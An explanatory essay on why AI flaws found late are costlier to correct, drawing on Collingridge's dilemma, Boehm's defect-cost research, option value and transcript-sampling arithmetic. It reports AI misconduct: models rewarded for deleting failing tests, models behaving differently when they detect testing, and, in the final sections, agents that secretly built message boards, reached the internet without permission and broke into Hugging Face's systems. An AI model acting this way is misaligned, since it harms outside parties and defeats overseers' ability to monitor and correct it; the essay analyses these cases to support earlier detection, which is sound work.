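# How late discovery of flaws in AI systems makes correction harder, and the practices that keep revision cheap

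## What correcting an AI system involves, and why timing matters

A flaw in an AI system is anything about the system, or about how its makers trained, tested or deployed it, that they would change if they knew about it. A flaw may be found within hours or go unnoticed in a released product for months. Correction includes everything from noticing the flaw to checking that the repair worked. It tends to be easier the sooner it starts, though how much harder it gets with delay has to be measured.

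Suppose a company is training a model to fix faulty programs and scores each attempt with automated tests. On some tasks, the company has accidentally let the model edit the test files too. Attempts that delete a failing test score as well as attempts that fix the program, so training makes both more common. On the fourth day, an engineer notices this while reading through the stored runs. She stops the training, removes the model's access to the test files, and restarts from a copy saved on the second day. The company has lost two days of computing, and nobody outside it has used the model.

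Now suppose nobody looks for a year. Removing the access takes as long as it would have taken on day four. But the company has since released the model and trained a successor partly on its output, and the successor may have picked up the same habit. Customers have merged thousands of the model's changes into their own programs. Some of those changes have tests missing, and no one has a list of which ones. The company has deleted most of the stored runs to save space, and the engineer who set up the tasks has left. Whoever fixes the flaw must now reconstruct its cause from incomplete records, and much of what needs repair belongs to customers.

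### How a model is made and used

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions would have been slightly better. This process can take weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

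In post-training, developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer (a person, another model or a set of tests) grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including methods the designers did not intend, such as deleting the tests. Developers call this reward hacking.

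The model learned to delete tests during training, and the habit is spread across its weights along with everything else it can do, so an engineer cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. She can train the model on new examples to reduce the habit, retrain from an earlier checkpoint, or leave the weights alone and add a filter or an instruction. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. Returning to one from before the flaw appeared removes the flaw, but also everything useful the model has learned since. Rolling back an older flaw therefore discards more useful learning, even if nobody outside the company has used the model yet.

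After a model is released, correcting it can also involve people the developer does not control. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can withdraw a version or replace it with an older one. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. In either case, developers may train new models from the first model's weights or on text it has produced.

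Developers also run models as agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. A wrong answer in a chat window mostly does harm when someone acts on it, but an agent's wrong action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it, and replacing the model does not reverse it. People can then read the transcript, which is the stored record of one run. It includes the inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

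### From first effect to verified repair

A flaw is detected when someone able to act recognises it as a flaw. The discovery delay is the time between the flaw's first effect, which usually goes unobserved, and its detection. If a tester spots the missing tests in the second month and mentions them to a colleague, but nothing changes until the twelfth, the delay runs from the first missing test to the twelfth month. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions that use AI can learn and change direction, lists what is needed to turn such an observation into a change in practice: a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry it out. An advisory panel can raise awareness and still fail this standard if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

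Containment stops further harm before anyone knows the cause, for example by halting a training run or cutting off an agent's access. Diagnosis is the search for the cause, which may lie in the scorer, the training data, the instructions given to the model, or a mixture of these. Repair removes the cause and, where possible, undoes the damage. Verification checks that the behaviour has stopped everywhere, not only in the situations that people test. Teams do not always follow this order. They often contain and diagnose at the same time, and they return to diagnosis if verification fails.

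Several things happen during the discovery delay, and they do not all burden the same stage.

| While the flaw goes unseen | Stage it burdens most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts expire, developers delete checkpoints, staff move on | Diagnosis | Engineers have fewer ways to tell one possible cause from another |
| Developers train new models from the flawed one | Repair | Each derivative model needs its own check and perhaps its own fix |
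| Customers and colleagues build their work around the behaviour | Containment | Withdrawing the model now breaks things that people rely on |
| Effects pile up outside the model | Repair and verification | New weights leave old damage in place, and nobody can be sure of having found it all |

Delay can also come after detection. A flaw's effects keep accumulating while a developer spends, say, three weeks deciding whether to withdraw a version, though once the flaw is known, someone can at least save the transcripts.

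*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a "correctable" AI system as having properties that roughly match these stages. Human monitors can observe and interpret the system's current state, which they must do to diagnose a failure. Drift away from the intended behaviour produces signals they can detect, and the system responds properly when they adjust it. The paper ranks silent drift as worse than misalignment from the start, because people may notice the drift too late. This is plausible because people are still checking the system on its first day.

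### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that technologies become harder to change as people learn more about their harms is older than language models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowledge of current or future harms and a workable way to change the technology to prevent them. These conditions seldom hold together, because people cannot foresee the need for change while change is still easy. By the time the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025).

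Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 people could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time later generations could see the pollution, the car was very hard to change. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one requires changing many.

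Collingridge never laid the argument out formally, but Croy (1996) did in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In Croy's version, one can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early, which fails because the predictions are unreliable, or by reacting to the consequences as they unfold, which fails because the technology has grown rigid. Writers on AI policy still use the argument. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, discuss it alongside the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Eguiluz and colleagues think AI makes the dilemma worse, because companies deploy systems continuously in high-stakes sectors and may recognise the consequences only after serious harm. They add that Collingridge never called the dilemma insurmountable.

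### Decisions that are cheap to correct

People quote Collingridge's answer less often than his problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people are bound to make mistakes and can never finally justify a decision in advance. Early in a technology's life, he thought, they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them, so they should look for the choice that will be easiest to correct if it proves wrong, rather than the one with the highest expected gain. They should then carry out a continuous "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error", which Croy considers perhaps the most important idea in the book.

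Readers disagree about how far Collingridge gave up on foresight. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels policy, credits him with two remedies, better knowledge at an early stage and stronger social control later, whereas Croy reads him as dismissing early prediction as doomed. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, offer a reading that reduces the conflict, in which people may know little about a particular technology but still have learned a good deal from past decisions of the same kind.

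The proposal uses four main terms. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can also undo quickly and cheaply. (AI researchers use the word differently, for a system that does not resist its operators' attempts to change it.) A system is controllable if it responds soon to adjustment and performs tolerably in the meantime. Collingridge called the expense of applying a remedy the control cost. Where nobody can know that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice then wastes less money. Flexibility means keeping future options open, for instance by running many small units instead of a few very large ones. Insensitivity to error, as Genus and Stirling report it, means that people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and that the mistake changes the final pay-off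 very little.

Collingridge treated corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as equivalent views of the same skill. Genus and Stirling distinguish corrigibility, which concerns repairing particular errors, from controllability, which concerns society's power to steer a technology's direction. For a single flaw in a single model, corrigibility is the more pressing concern.

One can put the shared idea as a sum, though Collingridge did not write it this way:

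C = M + L × (D + R) + K

Here C is the total cost of guarding against a flaw and correcting it, M is what the developer spends on monitoring, L is the harm the flaw does per day, D is the discovery delay in days, R is the days from discovery to a working repair, and K is the control cost. If L and K stayed fixed, each day of delay would add the same amount to C, and late discovery would be regrettable but not especially dangerous. Entrenchment is the claim that K grows as D grows. L may also grow as more people use the system. Increasing M is worthwhile when it shortens D enough to save more than the extra spending.

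Collingridge listed features that make a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, among other cases. Training a leading language model has all four. Serving the model to customers is more flexible, because a developer that hosts its own weights can switch users back to last month's version within hours, provided it kept that version. That flexibility may shrink once customers have built products that rely on the behaviour of one version.

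### Objections to the argument

Corrigibility costs money, and Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee that cars would cause smog, no one could have estimated the cost of a smog monitor. Errors will occur, but they may be rare or trivial, and a developer cannot spend its whole budget looking for them. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible option can be just as reasonable. Croy concludes that the case for corrigibility requires some ability to predict, and that it supports a weaker rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. He also points out that few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. The effects of an electric car, for example, were far easier to forecast in 1990.

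On balance, that last point supports Collingridge's advice, at least for AI. Developers cannot predict which flaw the next model will have, but they have seen reward hacking before and can work out how much work it takes to read a sample of transcripts each week. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws a similar lesson from forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It argues that experience refutes the starkest form of the dilemma, in which control is impossible. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants. The mechanisms of failure were harder to foresee in civil aviation and nuclear power, but operators built layers of precaution into equipment, procedures and training.

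The same article offers only limited comfort about AI, however. Its hard cases include technologies with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities and risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. A general-purpose language model fits both descriptions better than an airliner does. In many of the article's successes, control arrived late and then caught up, and it counts these as successes only where the damage did not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime.

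Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, criticizes the dilemma on different grounds, saying that it identifies a timing problem without explaining the cause. A developer at a software company may already know that something is wrong but not see its importance, or not be believed. In such cases, the need for change was foreseeable, and better forecasting would not have helped.

Genus and Stirling think the largest gap in Collingridge's account concerns power. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence a decision against stronger interests. Genus and Stirling also object that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems that seem to demand fast, sweeping action, such as climate change, and that the word "control" suggests someone can operate a technology like a machine. They still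 think it is worth demanding what they call the "Collingridge qualities" (inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility) of a technology and of the process that shapes it.

So it still makes sense to prefer decisions that can be corrected, but we also have to ask whose work counts when we judge how hard a correction is. In the case of the deleted tests, the developer might need only an afternoon to go back to an older version, but its customers would still have to search a year's worth of merged code for the missing tests.

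## How the cost of correction grows with delay

In the sum C = M + L × (D + R) + K, the single term K covers everything a remedy costs, whoever pays for it. That hides whether delay makes the engineers' work harder, the customers' work harder, or both. So it helps to split K up, and to drop M, which the developer spends on monitoring whether or not a flaw turns up. For a flaw that someone finds after D days, this leaves four parts:

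C(D) = H(D) + G(D) + F(D) + S(D)

H is the harm the flaw does before the repair takes effect. G is the cost of diagnosis, and F is the cost of repair, including the checks afterwards. S is the switching cost to people who have built their work around the system and must change that work when the system changes.

Harm (H) is the part most likely to rise with every day of delay. If use stays steady, H grows in proportion to the time the flaw has been active, and if use is growing, H grows faster. Diagnosis may stay equally difficult for weeks, then become harder once the developer's oldest logs expire. The work of repair jumps when a new training run starts from the flawed weights or uses text that the flawed model wrote, because the developer then has two models to fix. But a mistake in a model's written instructions may take an hour to fix whether the developer finds it on day 1 or day 300.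 Switching costs are close to zero before release, climb as customers build on the behaviour, and level off once most of the customers who would build on it have done so. Some flaws, such as garbling dates, never create switching costs because nobody designs a product that depends on them.

### An invented example

Suppose a service handles 5 million sessions a day, a flaw shows up in 1 of every 10,000, and the developer keeps its logs for 30 days. The flaw then affects 500 sessions a day. Suppose also that on day 45 the developer starts training a successor, partly on the first model's output. These figures are invented.

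| Day of discovery | Sessions touched | Touched sessions still on record | Models to check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 30 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1 |
| 60 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2 |
| 120 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 2 |

On day 4 the flaw has affected 2,000 sessions, all of them still on record. By day 120 it has affected 60,000, of which only 15,000 are on record. Those are enough for engineers to learn what the failure looks like, although they have to find them among 150 million stored sessions. The remaining records don't help them warn the people behind the other 45,000. The sessions from the first few days, which might have shown which change caused the flaw, are also gone.

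A daily average is therefore a poor guide to how much harder delay makes correction. Between day 4 and day 30, waiting adds 13,000 affected sessions but makes diagnosis and repair no harder. After day 30, the oldest remaining day of records is also lost with each further day, and on day 45 the repair work doubles. The developer knows both dates in advance, so a thorough check on day 29 is worth more than the same check on day 50. The table omits switching costs because they depend on what customers do with the answers, which traffic figures don't measure.

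### Boehm's curve

The example assumes that diagnosis and repair get harder with delay. Software engineers have studied this question since the 1970s. The best-known evidence is a chart in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) by Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW. It plots the relative cost of fixing an error at each stage of a project. One version shows a fortyfold rise between the writing of the requirements and acceptance testing, when users try the finished program. Another shows a hundredfold rise for large projects before delivery, and a much flatter line for small ones. The data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs.

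*Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) explains why errors take more work to fix when they are found later. If a team misunderstands what the customer wants and notices at once, it changes a sentence in the specification. If it notices during testing, it must rework and retest a large amount of design, code, documentation and training material based on the mistake. On this account, the length of the delay matters less than how much other work depends on the error.

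Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. They explained that they had added "often" because the ratio was nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture could also lower the ratio for large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules, as in their example of a million-line military system.

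The well-known curve rests on little data. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, searched the literature and found nine sources based on real projects, including Boehm's original four. Nearly every other citation led back to Boehm. Boehm's sources did not publish their individual data points, and two of them do not make clear whether "cost" means hours or money. A 2004 NASA report cited nine sets of figures as studies of the effect. Menzies and colleagues could trace only Boehm's to real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

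### The 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on newer records from 171 commercial projects, carried out between 2006 and 2014 in fields such as banking, medical devices and engineering design. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time to the minute and record the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. Two of the researchers work for the institute that created the method, as the paper discloses. The full database held 47,376 defect logs. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed, so the figure includes noticing the problem, fixing it and checking the fix.

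By the researchers' demanding standard, a delayed fix had to take "very much" more effort, meaning more than all the earlier stages added together. By median time, only errors made in planning met this standard. They took 8 minutes to resolve in the requirements review, 11 in design inspection and 24 in unit testing. This threefold rise was also the only one to pass the researchers' test for being both statistically reliable and more than small, and it is far below the rises on Boehm's chart. Coding errors took a median of 10 minutes in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing. Requirements errors took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing.

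Wilson (2021), reviewing *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, accepted its result after teaching Boehm's curve for more than twenty years. The result refutes the idea that a steep rise is a law of software. It is less clear whether it shows that delay has no effect, because fix times varied so widely within each stage that the study could easily have missed a moderate rise. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, an article for the programmers' association ACCU, Derek Jones fitted curves in which the time to fix a mistake grows with the square root of the number of stages between making it and finding it. On that pattern, a mistake that survives four stages takes twice as long to fix as one that survives one. Jones assumed that all stages are equally far apart, but thought a better model was unlikely to remove the upward trend.

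The study also stops at delivery. Menzies and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the older papers reported steep rises well before delivery, so an equally strong effect should have shown up in their own data. That is a fair answer to the older papers, but it leaves open what happens once people outside the project are using the product, which is when most of the processes that make an AI flaw hard to correct begin.

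The study also did not separate serious defects from trivial ones. The researchers reply that if defects that took very great effort to fix were common, they would show in the upper percentiles, and at the 90th percentile the steepest rise was again threefold. But the worst defects may be too rare to show at the 90th percentile. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3 percent of the defects caused about 90 percent of the downtime, although downtime is a different measure from repair effort.

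### Which result fits an AI system

Boehm's explanation partly reconciles the two findings. If an error becomes expensive because later work depends on it, short projects should show little of the effect. The median project among the 171 lasted 61 days and had a team of six. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may survive only in very large systems, or that modern tools and frequent revision may have brought it under control. In their example of an aircraft carrier, a bad early decision about the overall design may be too expensive to change later, while the teams that write software for the lifts or radar displays can revise their work as they go.

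A language model divides in much the same way. The instructions and filters around a hosted model are like the radar display, because a developer can change them in an afternoon and every user gets the new version. The flat curve is the better guess for flaws at that level. Pretraining is more like the ship, because all later training builds on it. Boehm and Basili recommend keeping fixes inside small modules, but developers mostly can't do that here, because what the model has learned is spread across its weights. Post-training lies between the two. It costs less to repeat than pretraining, but the developer must then recheck everything else the model learned from it.

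A flaw's location may matter more than its age. A two-day-old error in pretraining data can be harder to repair than a year-old error in a filter. Delay can also change the location, because a flaw in a filter can carry over into the next model's weights if the developer trains that model on the filtered output.

Both bodies of evidence measure engineering work (G and F) and contain almost nothing about harm to users or customers' switching costs. Even if the flat curve held for every part of an AI system, H would still grow by 500 sessions a day in the invented example. The case for finding flaws early therefore doesn't depend on Boehm being right, but any claim that repair itself becomes much harder needs evidence from AI systems.

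### When it pays to keep revision possible

A developer has to decide how much to spend on keeping correction easy before it knows of any flaw. Storing old checkpoints or keeping last month's version ready to run costs money, which is wasted if nothing goes wrong. In the 1970s, economists studied a similar decision about whether to build on wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave one of the two founding accounts of what economists call quasi-option value. This is the value of the information that people gain by putting off an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in two periods. The owner of a tract can develop it now or leave it. Development is permanent, but leaving it keeps both choices open for the second period, by which time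 the owner will have learned what each choice is worth. Let P be the second-period benefit of preserving the land and B the second-period benefit of building on it. Both are uncertain today, and E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(P, B)] − max(E[P], E[B])

The first term is the owner's expected value from learning first and then choosing the better option. The second is the expected value from choosing today the option that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns first can still make the choice they would have made today.

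The payoffs in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrate the value of being able to decide later. If an owner leaves a forest standing for now and then keeps it, the total payoff is 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be poor. Clearing it later gives a total of 140 either way. We can keep the arithmetic simple by assuming the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who commits to a plan today should preserve the forest, and can expect 190. An owner who waits to find out will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, and can expect 230. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value.

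Fisher stresses that this value requires both learning and flexibility. The owner gains nothing by waiting if they will learn nothing new or can no longer act on what they learn. A developer lacks the learning if it keeps every checkpoint but never examines its released model, and lacks the flexibility if it monitors closely but has deleted its old versions.

The same reasoning gives a rule for spending. Let p be the chance that a flaw turns up and needs correcting. A developer that pays to keep revision cheap spends that price for certain, and with probability p it also pays for an easy correction. A developer that saves the money pays for a hard correction with probability p. The first course costs less on average when

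price < p × (cost of a hard correction − cost of an easy correction)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a flaw is 10 percent, a hard correction costs $2 million and an easy one costs $200,000. The easy correction saves $1.8 million, so it is worth paying up to 10 percent of that, or $180,000, to keep correction easy. But the developer might prefer to live with the flaw than pay for a hard correction. If living with it costs $900,000, the easy correction saves only $700,000 and the limit falls to $70,000. If the developer also has only a 50 percent chance of noticing the flaw in time, the limit falls to $35,000.

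The rule partly answers Croy's complaint that Collingridge never said how much to spend on corrigibility. Nobody knows p, the chance of a flaw, for a new model, but a developer can use the rule to calculate how large p must be to justify a precaution. If storing a few extra checkpoints costs $18,000 and would save $1.8 million if there were a flaw, a 1 percent chance of a flaw is enough to justify it. A developer may not know whether the chance is 5 percent or 30 percent but still be confident that it is above 1 percent.

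Ordinary software projects offer a rough comparison, although the data concern reliability in general. Boehm and Basili report, from 161 projects, that highly dependable software costs about 50 percent more per instruction to develop than undependable software. But it costs about 15 percent less to maintain than to develop, whereas undependable software costs about 50 percent more to maintain than to develop. When maintenance makes up 70 percent of lifetime spending, the two cost about the same, before counting losses from defects in use. Developers have less time to recover the extra development cost on short-lived products, such as AI models that are replaced every few months.

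The analogy with land is weakest where it concerns learning. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Developers learn much about a model from people using it, so they learn less by holding it back than the theory assumes. A limited release that they can withdraw lets them learn more while keeping the decision open. Waiting can also do harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, postponing action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A developer that leaves a flawed model running while it looks for the ideal repair is in a similar position, which is a reason to contain the flaw first.

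Economists have few estimates of the size of quasi-option value in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter describes, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value they put on being able to wait and learn was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. These results vary too widely to apply a figure from land policy to AI.

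### AI safety debt

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, apply the idea of technical debt to the safety measures of the most advanced AI systems. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that saves time now but makes later changes harder. Wallich and Douglas define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. They argue that this debt is growing rapidly because developers racing to release new capabilities often choose safety measures that will not scale to more advanced and less transparent models.

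One can write the definition as a sum over gaps:

debt at time t = c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + cₙ(t)

Each c is the cost of closing one gap if the developer started at time t. The debt includes weaknesses that have not yet had any effect, as well as flaws that have.

Wallich and Douglas name four properties that make this debt harder to manage than technical debt. Capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably, so a gap left open can widen even if the safety measure stays the same. Adversaries or AI systems themselves may exploit a gap, so harm can rise suddenly when one of them discovers it. The harm falls largely on third parties, so a developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the savings from keeping correction cheap and spend too little on it. Closing a gap may also require solving an open scientific problem, so no one can say what the repair will cost.

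That last property can also make F fall as D grows. If researchers solve the problem next year, the repair will cost less then, and a developer that built an elaborate substitute this year will have wasted some of its money. Waiting may still be the worse choice because of the harm done in the meantime.

This position paper argues for the concept but does not measure the debt. Its claim of rapid growth could be true in two ways. Developers may be opening gaps faster than they close them, which raises n, or each gap may cost more to close the longer it stays open, which raises the individual costs. Only the second would show that delay makes correction harder. To test it, a developer would have to estimate the cost of closing one gap, leave it open for a year, and estimate the cost again.

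## Why flaws are found late, and what shortens the delay

A developer can't repair a flaw, or estimate how much work the repair would take, until someone notices it. Some flaws go unnoticed because they rarely appear. Others appear often, but in tests that measure something else, in systems that nobody monitors, or to people who don't report them. Reading more transcripts helps developers find the rare flaws but is much less useful for finding the others.

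### How many transcripts someone must read

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. Someone who reads one randomly chosen transcript misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and misses it in all of n transcripts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one sighting is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, reading 10,000 transcripts gives about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and reading 100,000 gives about a 63 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, you need to read about 300,000. For any rare behaviour, the number of transcripts needed for a 95 percent chance is about 3 divided by p, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a single run.

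The same arithmetic limits what a team can conclude from a clean test. A team that tests 10,000 runs and sees nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident only that the flaw affects fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. In the hypothetical service with 5 million sessions a day, that would still allow up to about 1,500 bad sessions on the day of release.

The flaw in that service appeared in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If the developer reads 1,000 random sessions a day, it needs 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw. Its logs are deleted after 30 days, so by then the first day's records are about to be lost. Reading 10,000 sessions a day shortens the wait to three days.

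The formula holds only if readers recognise the behaviour whenever it appears. A reader who overlooks half the cases needs twice as many transcripts. The formula also applies only to random sampling, and a developer can often get by with fewer transcripts by choosing which ones to read. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood gets worse are roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of its published rules for model behaviour, so someone who reads those first should need about half as many.

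### Tests that measure something else

Developers often write a test for a failure only after seeing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says this of the company's fixed tests, and concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. This can hide a flaw if they behave better in the test, but a test can also make a flaw look more common than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how the grading worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models.

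Many tests are also much shorter than the work that models now do. In a post about models that work for long stretches, OpenAI argues that a test is most useful when its tasks match the length and variety of real use. It had paused internal use of one such model after several incidents, then built new tests from the failures. Better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but a test built from a failure can't help find that failure sooner.

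ExploitGym, the test at the centre of OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer didn't check whether a model had reached its answer by the intended route, so a model that cheated could score as well as one that solved the problem. It was only after the incident that OpenAI wrote a test of how often models attack systems outside their task.

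### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's August technical report dates the events before the breach, including several occasions when staff had some of the evidence.

OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate, but they shared access to an internal store of software packages, and at least one left a file there as early as 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the store requesting a file it needed for its task but couldn't reach. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the store became an improvised message board.

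By 26 May, some agents had also used the store to reach the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of the forbidden internet access. This was two weeks after the first post and more than six weeks before the breach. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant.

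On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They had much of the diagnosis right two weeks before the breach, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The staff may have found this easier to conclude because ExploitGym has models attack software, so an alert about an attack looks less strange there than elsewhere.

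The agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store down, saved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The rebuild closed the weaknesses that responders knew about and erased the message board. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new board. OpenAI had repaired the store, but the agents' behaviour was part of the flaw. The model behind most of the later activity had trained while the first board was open, and training had rewarded some behaviour of this kind.

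The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data were affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to the agents. On 20 July the responders found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and connected the two investigations. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

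The discovery delay was 69 days, counted from the first post on the message board. For the last 55 of those days, someone at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. Rarity explains very little of this delay, and Gogoll's point about knowledge that nobody acts on fits the case better.

OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its shorter post that they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Both happened. The leaders in July lacked information that colleagues had held since May, and the on-call staff in June had the information but judged it less serious than it was.

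Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. If responders had restarted it after patching the store, as they did in July, the agents might have found another way out. Stopping it would have helped if that had given people time to ask why agents on separate tasks were cooperating.

Another delay followed the last alert, which the tool raised at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A delay of that length would probably have made little difference in May, but by July the harm per day had grown so much that a few hours mattered.

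### What the late response cost

In early July, OpenAI had rebuilt one service and lost about two days of evaluations. Its response after 20 July was much larger. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It wiped the compromised machines it knew about and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. It also removed the package store from that research environment.

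By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job involving the internal model's family, and they locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) for the internal model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff shut down one more checkpoint, which the first search had missed. To reconstruct what had happened, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently.

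The disruption also affected models that had not taken part. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant, but gives no figure. Hugging Face also had to make repairs, because the agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

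Delay does not account for all of this. OpenAI says it was also preparing for the capabilities of Astra, its next model, so it would have needed some of the new safeguards anyway. The repair in early July took little work partly because it was incomplete. A thorough response in late May would have taken more than two days of evaluations, but it would have come before the break-in at another company and before the internal model had finished several more weeks of training.

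### Other cases from 2026

In May, OpenAI's agents also began using a German-language wiki for programmers as a message board. The wiki was public and had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, two of those researchers, who had no access to OpenAI's systems, found the activity in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Noticing so many posts on a nearly inactive site didn't require a large sample, but it did require someone to look.

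OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said it had treated the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

Other developers looked harder once they knew what to look for. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a breach of real-world systems during testing in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Even an audit the size of Anthropic's has about a 76 percent chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000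 runs.

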